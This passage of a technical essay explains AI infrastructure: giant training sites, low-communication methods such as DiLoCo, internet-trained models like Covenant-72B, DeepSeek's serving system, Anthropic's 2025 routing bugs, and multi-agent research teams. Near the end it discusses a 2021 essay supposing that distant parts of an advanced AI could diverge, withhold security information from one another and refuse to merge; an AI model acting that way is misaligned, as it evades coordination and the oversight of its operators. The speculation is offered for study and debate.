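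Electricity is only a rough guide to computing power, because newer chips do more with each watt. Epoch AI estimated that Meta's Prometheus site had the computing power of about 760,000 H100 chips in May 2026, 46 times as many as Llama 3 used. If all that hardware could work on one job as efficiently as Meta's cluster did in 2024, it would do the arithmetic of the entire Llama 3 run in about 35 hours. The record for the largest site had doubled about every seven months since August 2024.

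Companies are planning even bigger sites. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. OpenAI has agreed to lease a site in Ohio that would start at 4,250 megawatts and might grow to 8,000, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI to lease massive new AI data centre in US* (2026).

Outsiders cannot infer the size of the largest training run from the size of a site, because a company can divide a site among many jobs or customers. A single run can also use several campuses, but Epoch AI describes this as uncommon and says developers have demonstrated it only below the largest scale. The biggest runs of 2026 therefore probably still take place at a single campus each, although outsiders can rarely check.

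### One set of weights, any number of users

Training Llama 3 took more than 2,000 servers, but the finished model can run on two of them. Its 810 gigabytes of weights fit in their combined memory, with room left for users' contexts. Meta published the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, change its instructions or train it further.

Two competing firms could each use Llama 3 405B for their own purposes, while another developer could give a thousand instances of it one task and a shared memory. The chips work in lockstep only during training, so we can't infer from that how many agents will run on the trained weights.

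## DiLoCo and its successors: training one model across distant sites

Meta's method for training Llama 3 would be very slow over a long distance. Suppose Meta had divided its 16,384 chips between two distant campuses, with half of the replicas at each, and joined them with a link that carries 100 gigabits a second. After every step, each campus would need to send its gradients to the other. At two bytes for each of the 405 billion weights, the gradients come to 810 gigabytes, which would take about 65 seconds to send. The chips need only about six seconds to compute a step, so they would be idle more than 90% of the time, and a 67-day run would take over two years.

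Engineers can solve this by building a much faster fibre link or by changing the training method so that the sites communicate less. Large companies can afford the fibre, but groups that train over the public internet can't, so they have had to change the method.

### Hundreds of steps between exchanges

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), short for Distributed Low-Communication, proposed letting each site train alone for hundreds of steps before it exchanges anything with the others. The Google DeepMind researchers adapted the idea from federated learning, in which many devices train copies of a model on their own data and combine the copies from time to time.

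Each round begins with the same weights, θ, at every site. The sites train their copies on different text for H steps, using an ordinary optimiser (the "inner" optimiser). Site i finishes with weights θ_i and calculates how far it has moved:

Δ_i = θ − θ_i.

The sites exchange these differences and average them over all k sites:

Δ = (Δ_1 + … + Δ_k) / k.

An "outer" optimiser then updates θ, using Δ as if it were a gradient. Every site copies the new θ, and the next round begins.

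A weight might start a round at 0.50 and, after 500 steps, reach 0.56 in London and 0.52 in Tokyo. A plain average would set it to 0.54. DiLoCo's outer optimiser also uses momentum, a running record of the changes in earlier rounds. If those rounds also raised the weight, momentum makes this increase larger. Douillard and colleagues found that plain averaging performed poorly and that momentum worked best.

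The method is based more on experiments than on theory. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) point out in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* that Δ is generally not the gradient of any function, so the usual mathematics of training does not strictly apply. DiLoCo probably avoids the usual problems with averaging separately trained networks because the sites return to shared weights every round, before their copies of the model drift too far apart.

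If Meta's two hypothetical campuses exchanged data every 500 steps, they would train for 50 minutes and then spend 65 seconds on the transfer. These transfers would take about 2% of the time and add roughly a day and a half to the 67-day run.

The link would still be idle for 50 minutes and then have to carry everything at once. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into pieces and exchanges them at different times while the chips keep training. Developers can also send each number in four bits instead of 16, which would cut the 65 seconds to about 16 seconds.

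### What the model loses

In the first experiments, DiLoCo did at least as well as ordinary data parallelism. Douillard and colleagues trained a model with 150 million weights on eight groups of chips that exchanged data every 500 steps. It reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for data parallelism with the same amount of text and computing (lower perplexity means the model predicts text better). Exchanging data every 1,000 steps resulted in 2.9% higher perplexity than exchanging it every 50 steps.

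Adding more groups had less and less effect. Going from 8 groups to 64 used eight times as much computing and text but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

That model was about 2,700 times smaller than Llama 3 405B. Charles and colleagues trained larger models and kept the total amount of text fixed, so extra replicas could not help by training on more of it. The table gives the change in loss, a measure of prediction error, compared with ordinary data parallelism. A positive number means DiLoCo did worse.

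| Weights in the model | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

Charles and colleagues concluded that DiLoCo compares better with ordinary training as models grow. Their results clearly support this up to 2.4 billion weights, but between 2.4 billion and 10 billion the penalty with four replicas stayed at about 0.3%. They predicted the best settings for the biggest models from smaller ones instead of searching for them, which may have hidden some improvement. DiLoCo also slightly beat ordinary training when it used a single replica, which has no other replicas to exchange updates with. Some of its benefit therefore comes from the outer optimiser, which a company could use at one site.

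Making up for a small difference in loss can take a lot of extra computing. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates from these results that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computing power. If the penalty kept growing at the same rate, a run over 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as a centralised run to produce an equally good model. Nobody has tested DiLoCo with anything like 10,000 sites.

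There is also less evidence for long gaps between exchanges than one might infer from the 2% figure. Charles and colleagues mostly used 30 steps between exchanges, although they found that larger models tolerated longer gaps better. In *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), the largest model trained with 500-step gaps had 1.1 billion weights. With an exchange every 30 steps, Meta's two campuses would spend more than a quarter of their time sending data, or about 8% with four-bit numbers.

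### Sites that don't wait for each other

In the original DiLoCo, every site has to wait for the slowest one before each exchange. A Google team removed this wait in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). Each group of chips, or "learner", trains continuously. A central program collects pieces of the weights from the learners and combines them once a minimum number of learners have sent theirs. If there is time to spare, it waits a little longer for the others. It gives more influence to learners that have processed more text. A learner that drops out catches up when it returns.

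The team simulated a system of 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, so one failed every 13 seconds. A single cluster would use 40% of its capacity for useful training, even if it could drop faulty parts and carry on. Dividing the same chips among 16 learners would raise that to 86%. The team had only thousands of real chips, so it tested how failures affect the model by shrinking the batches to imitate them. These models performed about as well as models trained the ordinary way.

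A learner that loses its connection keeps training, although its weights drift away from the others'. Training can tolerate this because a slightly outdated change to the weights is usually still useful. A disconnected copy of the bank's ledger has to stop, because consistency matters more than staying in service when the bank could lose money by paying out the same £80 twice.

The learners therefore hold slightly different models at any moment, and they stay close only because they keep merging. During training, at least, they can learn separately for most of an hour and still combine what they have learned, whereas Yudkowsky argued in the 2008 debate that a thousand scientists cannot match a single mind because they share ideas so slowly. The finished model is a single set of weights, the same size and speed as if it had been trained in one place.

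### Training over the public internet

Several small companies have used these methods to train models on computers that belong to many owners. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion weights, on 1 trillion tokens. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) says the run used computers from 30 providers in five countries, with at most 14 servers (112 chips) taking part at once. The servers alternated between training separately for about 38 minutes and exchanging data for one to seven minutes. They spent 96% of the time computing when they were all in the United States, and 83% when they were on three continents.

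Much of the engineering dealt with unreliable connections. A fast link could become slow for no apparent reason, so a program kept measuring the links and changing the order in which the servers passed data. When a new server joined, the others stopped for 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the current model.

INTELLECT-1 was a weak model, but about as good as expected for the amount of computing used to train it. Epoch AI estimates that it was roughly as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from about the same time that used a similar amount.

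Prime Intellect made its next model, INTELLECT-2, by applying reinforcement learning to an existing model with 32 billion weights. This kind of training is easier to spread out because most of the computers only generate attempts at problems. They need a recent copy of the weights, though it can be several updates old, and they do not have to exchange gradients. Epoch AI reports that more than 800 machines took part. Prime Intellect went back to a centralised cluster for INTELLECT-3, a larger project.

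Nous Research used its Psyche network to train Consilience, a model with 40 billion weights. Its method exchanges data at every step but sends the largest changes first and saves up the smaller ones. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Consilience trained on 1.2 trillion tokens. It did worse than INTELLECT-1 on all seven of their benchmarks, despite being four times as large. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, Consilience scored 24.2% and INTELLECT-1 32.7%. The comparison cannot show whether the training method, the data or something else caused the difference.

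Lidin and colleagues' own model, Covenant-72B, is the largest well-documented model trained over the internet. It has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join without approval, so the participating machines were data-centre servers rather than home computers. At least 70 participants joined, with up to 20 contributing to each round.

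Since participants were strangers, a program called a validator checked their work. It measured whether each participant's update made the model better at predicting text, and whether the update helped more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text. If it didn't help more on the assigned text, the participant had probably copied someone else's update. The project rewarded useful contributions through a blockchain, a shared public ledger.

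The participants exchanged updates every 30 steps. From each block of 4,096 changes, they sent only the 64 largest and kept the rest to add to later rounds. Each change they sent took two bits, plus 12 bits to mark its position. This made each update more than 146 times smaller. Lidin and colleagues report that each round took 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time.

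The 70 seconds do not fit the link speeds in the report. Even after compression, one participant's update is about 2 gigabytes, and each participant had to download updates from up to 19 others. Downloading them at the stated limit of 500 megabits a second would take about ten minutes, and the chips would be computing only about two-thirds of the time. The figures fit much better if the limit was meant to be 500 megabytes a second, which is eight times faster. The result would still be impressive, but weaker evidence that cheap internet connections are enough.

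Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6% of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it on nearly twice as many tokens in a single cluster. Covenant-72B did slightly worse on some other tests. Their training data also differed, so the comparison shows only that training over the internet did not severely harm Covenant-72B's performance.

0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, disputes the record, claiming that it trained a model with 107 billion weights in July 2025. The number of weights alone is weak evidence of how much training a model received. In March 2026 the company was only starting to retrain the model publicly, and it promised to release the resulting weights and test results. Covenant-72B's weights are already public, so other people can test the model.

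Another approach lets people contribute consumer hardware. In *Agora* (2026), the company Pluralis reports a 40-day run in which contributors supplied 330 machines, most with consumer GPUs. The machines split one model, Pluralis-8B, between them, so none had to hold all of it. This split requires them to exchange activations constantly, but that becomes less of a bottleneck as models grow. Doubling the width of a layer doubles the activations they must send but roughly quadruples the computation, so each machine has more to do between messages. Pluralis had also found a way to make the activations up to 100 times smaller.

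The rule of six operations per weight per token gives a rough comparison of these runs with Llama 3.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | Participants | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 30 providers, up to 14 servers at once | 6 × 10^22 |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants only | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70, up to 20 at once | 4.8 × 10^23 |
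| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 330 contributed machines | 2.6 × 10^22 |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | One company at one site | 3.8 × 10^25 |

Training Covenant-72B took about an eightieth of the computing that Meta used for Llama 3 two years earlier. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 1,000 times as many as Covenant-72B. The leading models of 2026 have probably used even more.

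### How far the internet route could go

Epoch AI found that the computing used in the largest internet-based projects had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with a recent rate of fivefold a year for the leading models. If both trends continued, the internet projects would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI does not expect this because it doubts the projects could gather enough chips.

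Epoch AI used two precedents to estimate how much today's training networks could grow. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, had enough computing power at its peak to do 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, about half of what it took to train Llama 3. The Bitcoin network uses equipment worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for an AI site of roughly a gigawatt and a training run of 3 × 10^27 operations. Epoch AI estimated that today's networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000 and, with longer runs as well, could train models with 50 to 5,000 times as much computing as before.

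The range is very wide, and Epoch AI's estimate that the rapid growth could last three to six years looks too long. At twenty times a year, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years. Growth may already have slowed. Covenant-72B used only about 1.6 times as much computing as Consilience, and Pluralis-8B used far less than either, though a few runs are not enough to establish a trend.

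Even if internet projects stay well behind, they could make it harder to enforce rules that depend on finding large data centres.

### Training over several company campuses

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on AI governance, distinguishes community projects run over the internet from large companies that train one model across several of their own clusters. These companies can lay private fibre between their clusters, so they have less need to reduce communication.

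Google used ordinary data parallelism to spread the training of Gemini 2.5 over several nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. Nvidia tested a similar method in 2025 with a model of 340 billion weights and two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft, which has Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, has described a network that would let a single very large training run use data centres in several regions, but this doesn't show that it has done such a run.

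Epoch AI explored how far companies could take this with a hypothetical training run that would use 10 gigawatts, nearly ten times the power of the largest AI site in 2026. Fibre totalling 4,800 kilometres would connect 23 data centres in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. In 100 days, the data centres could perform 5 × 10^28 operations, 100 times as many as it took to train Grok 4. The model would have 72 trillion weights and use 4 trillion of them for each token.

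The sites would exchange gradients after every step, as Llama 3's replicas did. Each step would take nearly five seconds, and Epoch AI wanted the exchange to add no more than 5%, or about a quarter of a second. Light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 kilometres of fibre, so the delay from distance would use only a tenth of that time. Sending the gradients in the remaining time would require links of 6 million gigabits a second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Over such a link, Llama 3's 810 gigabytes would take about a millisecond to send.

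Epoch AI estimated that this network would cost about $410 million, including the switches at each site. That is less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and the servers would cost another $150 billion. Because the sites synchronise at every step, the model would avoid DiLoCo's loss of accuracy. The estimate leaves out the work of making thousands of kilometres of cable and 23 sites operate together reliably, and nobody has publicly demonstrated such a run near that scale.

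### Spreading out or building one large site

Electricity is the main reason to spread training across sites. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that it is hard to supply five gigawatts in one place, even as the United States expands its power supply. Epoch AI reports that requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months. It also cites an estimate that the existing American grid could supply another 76 gigawatts if data centres cut their use for about 22 hours a year. Utilities may also prefer several smaller customers in different regions, because the bankruptcy of one huge customer could leave them with expensive unused equipment. A company that runs out of room or power at one campus can add another.

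Resilience is a weaker reason to use several sites than it might seem, because the run survives a fire or power cut at one site only if the others can carry on without it. If the sites exchange gradients at every step, each link between them is another part whose failure can stop them all. A method such as Decoupled DiLoCo lets the other sites continue, but the company has to accept any loss of accuracy.

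A single campus is simpler to build and run because the company deals with one set of permits and one local workforce, and its engineers have fewer network links to manage. It can also use any training method that works across distant sites, as well as methods that need constant communication and may work only at one site. For these reasons, Epoch AI expected companies to build the largest sites they could and to spread a training run across several only when they had no alternative, probably at around 10 gigawatts. OpenAI's plan for a site in Ohio that might reach 8 gigawatts fits that expectation.

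The need to keep weights secret is another reason to train at fewer sites. In data parallelism and DiLoCo, every site holds a full copy of the weights, so a company with 23 sites has to protect them from theft at all 23. Training with strangers would be worse, because the participants would have the model before it was finished. This did not matter for INTELLECT-1 or Covenant-72B, whose developers planned to publish the weights anyway. Pluralis is trying to avoid this problem by giving each participant only part of the model, and its researchers have proposed a way to stop participants from extracting usable weights even from their own parts. If that works at a larger scale, a group could train and run a model together without any member having a copy.

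## DeepSeek's servers: where a single conversation runs

A company that holds all of a model's weights can run it wherever it has enough chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has published unusually detailed accounts of how it does this, which let readers follow a conversation through its machines. *Day 6*, from early 2025, describes the system that served its V3 and R1 models and gives traffic figures for 24 hours on 27 and 28 February. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains the hardware. DeepSeek has since released newer models, but SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, describes engineers serving DeepSeek V4 with the same main techniques.

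V3 and R1 share a design, a mixture of experts with 671 billion weights in 61 layers. In 58 of those layers, a router picks eight of 256 experts for each token, and every token also goes through one shared expert. Each token therefore uses only about 37 billion of the weights.

### Reading the prompt

When a user pastes in a long contract and asks what it means, a load balancer looks for a group of chips with room for the request. DeepSeek uses separate groups for prefill, when the model reads the prompt, and decoding, when it writes the reply. Prefill can process thousands of tokens together because the whole prompt is available from the start, whereas decoding has to produce one token before it can begin the next. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) describes DeepSeek's diagram of the system, in which each stage has its own load balancers and both can use an external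 store of earlier results.

Those results, called keys and values, are lists of numbers. The model calculates one of each for every token in every layer. When it processes a later token, it uses the keys to determine which earlier tokens are relevant and takes information from their values. Like other activations, keys and values depend only on the text up to their token, so the system stores them instead of recalculating them for each new token.

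This store takes up 516 kilobytes per token in Llama 3 405B, according to Zhao and colleagues, but only 70 kilobytes in V3, which keeps a compressed version. In DeepSeek's traffic, the average new token had 4,989 tokens of text before it. The keys and values for that much text take up about 350 megabytes in V3 and would take up 2.6 gigabytes in Llama 3. Once the prefill group has read the contract, a decoding group needs this data to start the reply.

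| | Prefill group | Decoding group |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 4 | 18 |
| Chips | 32 | 144 |
| Experts on each chip, per layer | 9, plus the shared one | 2, plus the shared one |
| Average tokens per second per server | 73,700 read | 14,800 written |

The chips are Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower links to comply with regulations. Each group holds a full copy of the model, plus 32 extra copies of experts in each layer. The extra copies are needed because the router sends more tokens to some experts than to others, and one overloaded chip would delay the rest.

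### Writing the reply among strangers

Within the decoding group, each conversation has a home chip that holds its keys and values. In each layer, the home chip first uses them to add information from the earlier text to the current token's activations. The router then picks eight experts, and the home chip sends the activations to the chips that hold those experts. Those chips run the experts and send the results back to the home chip, which adds them up. The home chip runs the shared expert itself.

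The router chooses again at every layer for every token, as Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains, so the next layer usually uses different chips. One chip holds the conversation's memory, but if the router spread its choices evenly, about 139 of the group's 144 chips would help calculate each token.

Each of these chips serves many users at once. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens a second, while each decoding server generated 14,800. A group of 18 servers was therefore generating about 12,700 replies at once, or 88 per chip. Each token in a user's reply took about 48 milliseconds, which left less than a millisecond for each layer. In that time, an expert processed the user's token in the same batch as hundreds of tokens from other people's conversations.

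Batching makes the service affordable. A chip has to fetch an expert's weights from memory, which takes as long for one token as for a few hundred. Models with many experts need large batches because the average expert receives one token in 32. With 50 replies in progress, it would get fewer than two tokens at a time, and the chip would spend nearly all its time fetching weights. With 12,700 replies, it gets about 400. DeepSeek also splits each batch in two, so the chips can process one half while data for the other half travels between them.

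DeepSeek's traffic figures are consistent with each other. The service wrote 168 billion tokens in the 24 hours, which means an average of about 93,000 replies were in progress at once. At the speeds in the table, writing them takes about 131 decoding servers, or seven groups, and reading the 608 billion input tokens takes about 95 more. The total of about 226 nearly matches the average of 226.75 servers that DeepSeek reports.

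LMSYS, an outside team, got similar performance. Its *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a system of 96 H100 chips that generated 22,300 tokens a second per server. The test used 2,000-token prompts, which are easier to handle than the longer texts in DeepSeek's real traffic, and the H100 has faster links than the H800.

DeepSeek assumes that a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, so a private decoding group of 144 chips would cost $288 an hour. When 12,700 replies share the group, each costs about two cents an hour. Zhao and colleagues report that the complete V3 model can also run on a $10,000 server with a consumer GPU, where it writes nearly 20 tokens a second, about as fast as DeepSeek's customers received them. V3 can therefore produce a reply without 144 chips, but DeepSeek uses that many because they can serve many users cheaply.

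### Where the next message goes

When the user asks a follow-up question about the contract, the model needs the whole conversation again, including the contract. DeepSeek keeps keys and values on disk for this purpose, and those for 56.3% of all input tokens were already there. For R1, it charged 14 cents per million for these tokens and 55 cents per million for tokens it had to process afresh.

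If the follow-up goes to a different replica, that replica can load the stored keys and values, or recalculate them from the text if they are missing. But a company may prefer to keep a conversation in one place. Anthropic describes its routing as "sticky", meaning that later messages tend to return to the server that handled the earlier ones. The user's conversation therefore probably moves between replicas less often than the design would allow.

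DeepSeek used up to 278 servers for its chatbot and other customers during the day. At night, when there were fewer requests, it switched some of them to research and training, so a chip used to explain the contract in the afternoon could be training a different model by midnight.

It is therefore hard to say which hardware a conversation runs on. While the model is writing, the conversation takes up part of one chip's memory and briefly uses more than a hundred other chips. Between messages, it may exist only as text and stored numbers on a disk. Thousands of conversations can share the same chips, but this does not give them shared information or goals, so whether they belong to one agent or many is a separate question.

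### One model on three kinds of chip

The replicas can run on different kinds of hardware. Anthropic runs its Claude models on Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, according to the company's report *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The company aims to give users the same quality on all three, but three overlapping bugs prevented this in August and early September 2025.

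In the first, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. A routine change to the load balancing then made the error more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Sticky routing made the problem worse for some of them, because their next messages usually went to the same wrong server. The error affected fewer than one in 200,000 requests made through Google's cloud service.

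The second bug came from a bad setting on Anthropic's TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a user who asked a question in English might see Thai characters in the middle of the answer.

The third bug also affected TPUs, and arose partly because the model is too big for one chip. Anthropic divides its models over "tens of chips or more", so the probabilities of the possible next tokens sit on different chips, which have to work together to rank them. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens as the most likely, and sometimes the best token dropped out altogether. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. They removed it in late August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause, and this exposed a fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut sometimes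 gave completely wrong results, but only with certain models and batch sizes, so the quality of a user's answer could depend on how many other requests the chips were processing.

Anthropic's tests missed these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Two replicas with identical weights can therefore behave differently, and testing a model on one kind of chip may miss a fault that appears only on another. These errors came from the systems that run the models, and they gave no replica a different aim. Anthropic fixed them by changing the routing and software, without retraining the models.

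### What distance would cost

The chips in a decoding group have to be close together because they exchange data in every expert layer. Zhao and colleagues measured delays of 2.8 to 5.6 microseconds for small messages between servers in a data centre. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel through 1,000 kilometres of fibre, roughly a thousand times as long.

Suppose DeepSeek put half of a decoding group at each of two sites 1,000 kilometres apart. The chance that all eight of a token's experts are at its home site is only about one in 256, so almost every expert layer would have to wait for data to go to the other site and come back. The added delay for each token would be

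58 layers × 2 exchanges × 5 ms = 580 ms.

A token would take about 0.63 seconds instead of 0.05, and a reply of 500 tokens would take more than five minutes instead of 24 seconds. A dense model would also slow down if engineers split its layers this way. Llama 3 405B has 126 layers with two exchanges in each, which would add about 1.3 seconds per token.

The chips could work on other conversations while they waited, but to stay as busy as before, they would need about 13 times as many replies in progress. The keys and values for those replies would need about 400 gigabytes on each chip, five times its total memory.

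Engineers can reduce the delay in other ways. V3 has a small extra module that guesses the token after the next one, and the full model then checks the guess. Zhao and colleagues report that the guess is right 80–90% of the time and makes V3 write 1.8 times as fast. With this module, the two sites would add about 0.3 seconds per token instead of 0.6. A developer could also train the router to choose experts at the same site. DeepSeek did something similar in its training cluster, limiting each token to experts on at most four of eight servers. A stricter limit might make distant sites practical, but it could make the model worse because the router would have fewer experts to choose from.

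Splitting the model once, between two layers, would slow replies much less. The first site would run the early layers and send the activations to the second, which would run the rest and send back the finished token. This would add 5 milliseconds in each direction, so users would get about 17 tokens a second instead of 21, which they might not notice. The sites would also exchange far less data. For each token, V3 passes 7,168 numbers between two layers, or about 14 kilobytes, compared with about 10 megabytes for the exchanges with the experts. For all 12,700 replies together, the link would carry about 25 gigabits a second, well within the capacity of the 100-gigabit link that was too slow for Llama 3's gradients.

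A company that can fit the whole replica at one site has little reason to do even this. It can send the user's message to a distant replica, which adds the long-distance delay once per reply instead of once per token.

Newer hardware makes it even more useful to keep the chips close together. With the links that DeepSeek had, Zhao and colleagues calculated that the exchanges between chips alone would limit V3 to about 67 tokens a second per user. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 chips with links 18 times as fast, which would raise the limit to about 1,200. They call this figure purely theoretical, but LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports that a real system reached 13,386 tokens a second per chip across all users, 4.8 times as many as on the H100. At the theoretical limit, a token would take 0.8 milliseconds, so a single 5-millisecond trip to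 another site would take about six times as long as generating the token.

### Volunteers' computers in a chain

People who cannot fit a large model on their own machine may accept slow replies in order to use one. *Petals* (2022) introduced a system that lets them pool their computers over the internet. *Integrating LLMs with ITS* (2025), a review of language models in transport, describes how each server holds some of the model's layers and the user's computer forms a chain of servers that covers all of them. The system can keep running if a server leaves.

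Petals splits the model between layers, so the delay grows with the number of servers in the chain, not the number of layers. If each token made ten trips of 20 milliseconds, it would take at least 200 milliseconds, and the user would get at most five tokens a second. A program therefore looks for the chain that can run all the layers in the least time. *An Explorative Study on Distributed Computing Techniques in Training and Inference* (2025) takes this method as its starting point.

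A conversation on Petals can run across distant machines that belong to different people. It is still a single conversation with one model, because the servers only carry out successive parts of one calculation. They need to coordinate only on which layers each will run.

### Whether delay would split a mind

Some writers have argued that distance could eventually split an AI into separate agents, as well as slow it down. If the parts of a very fast mind have to wait a long time for updates from each other, they will hold different information and may start to act independently.

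This worry predates language models. Sandberg (1999) studied the physical limits on "Jupiter brains", hypothetical planet-sized computers, in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*. In one of his designs, a nearly solid sphere thousands of kilometres across, connections between processors fill more than 99.9% of the volume, even though only 1% of the connections are long-range. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Upload/Download*, who took part in early discussions of Jupiter brains, doubts that one could "be of one mind" if much of it did not know the current situation.

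Sandberg's later post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* gives a way to measure the problem. A signal moving at the speed of light, c, takes at most 2R/c to cross a sphere of radius R, and 36R/35c on average to travel between two random points in it. For a computer the size of Jupiter, that is up to 0.47 seconds, and about 0.24 seconds on average. Whether this is too long depends on how long each part takes to do one step of its own work. In the human brain, signals take from a few milliseconds to 100 milliseconds, and neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, or once every 10 milliseconds. The longest delays therefore last about ten steps, and people still act as one agent.

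For an AI on Earth, the answer depends heavily on what counts as a step. A signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel through 10,000 kilometres of fibre. In that time, a 1-gigahertz chip goes through 50 million cycles, but a model that writes 100 tokens a second produces only five tokens. If two instances on different continents exchange text, each is missing about the last five tokens the other has written, which is rarely enough to change a plan. By Sandberg's measure, they are closer together than the most distant parts of a brain, although a brain's parts exchange much richer signals than text.

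The effect of distance also depends on how much work the machines do between messages. A layer cannot start until the previous one has finished, so placing V3's experts far apart would add more than a hundred long trips to every token, which would make the model too slow to be useful. Distance hardly affects two instances working together, because each can write whole paragraphs before they need to exchange messages.

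A much faster AI would have more trouble. At 100,000 tokens a second, an instance would write 5,000 tokens, about ten pages, before a message could cross the same 10,000 kilometres. A radio signal takes at least three minutes to reach Mars, so even at today's speeds an instance there would be at least 18,000 tokens behind one on Earth.

*An argument for expecting distributed, multi-agent AI systems*, a 2021 essay, takes this reasoning further. An advanced AI has to keep learning after its release because the world keeps changing. Some of what it needs to learn is local, and moving that data to a central processor takes time and energy, so the AI is likely to develop regional centres that process data and send on only a compressed version. Different parts will then know different things at any moment. The essay concludes that these parts will come to behave as separate agents, and that even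 small delays would matter to a very advanced AI because it would run so fast.

The essay treats unity as a matter of degree. Parts of a body cooperate because whatever harms one of them, such as a poison, soon harms the rest. Parts of an AI that share less information have less reason to cooperate. Two of them might exchange weather forecasts but withhold anything that affects their security. In one of the essay's examples, an AI sends part of itself to a far corner of the universe. When the part returns, each side may suspect that the other has changed its plans, and may hesitate to merge.

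The author presents this as an argument worth discussing, not as proof, and accepts that a distributed AI might stay coordinated tightly enough to count as a singleton. The weakest step is the last one, from different information to different goals. Staff in a company's London and Tokyo offices know different things without becoming rivals. For the parts of an AI to split, the new information would have to change their goals or make them stop trusting each other.

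Today's serving systems also lack the continual learning that the essay assumes. DeepSeek's replicas have fixed weights, so they do not diverge however far apart they are. During training, copies at different sites do diverge, but DiLoCo lets them learn separately for hundreds of steps and then merges them. A future AI that learned while in use could do the same, but it would stay unified only if its copies merged often enough to keep up with their changes. On Earth, a delay of 50 milliseconds leaves plenty of time for that unless the AI learns extremely quickly.

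DeepSeek's figures suggest that the volume of information limits sharing between instances more than distance does. The system keeps the 88 conversations on one chip separate, even though their keys and values sit in the same memory. If it instead let every instance read everything the others wrote, each would have to follow about 93,000 replies growing by a total of 1.9 million tokens a second. That would fill V3's maximum context of 128,000 tokens in less than a tenth of a second, and the reading for just one instance would take 26 prefill servers. Moving all the instances into one room would not help. If many instances are to work on a common task, each has to work with a small selection of the others' information.

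## Agent teams built on purpose: when many instances beat one

Developers usually handle this with a hierarchy. One instance manages the task, gives parts of it to other instances and reads only their reports. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a team of this kind, which answers research questions for Claude users.

Engineers call each member of such a team an agent, meaning an instance that uses tools, such as a search engine, in a loop. It acts, reads the result and decides what to do next. Under the definition based on goals, the whole team might still be one agent.

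Suppose a user asks for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. A lead agent makes a plan and saves it outside its context, because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. It then starts several sub-agents, each with its own context, and assigns each some of the companies. A sub-agent searches the web, judges what it has found and searches again until it can send back a list. The lead agent merges the lists and starts more sub-agents if there are gaps. Finally, another agent matches the claims in the answer to their sources.

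The lead agent has to write good instructions. In an early version, it told sub-agents to "research the semiconductor shortage". One studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. The early system also sometimes started 50 sub-agents for a simple question. Anthropic then taught the lead agent to give each sub-agent an objective, a format for its report, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits. It also added rules for how many agents to use: one for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research.

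### What a report leaves out

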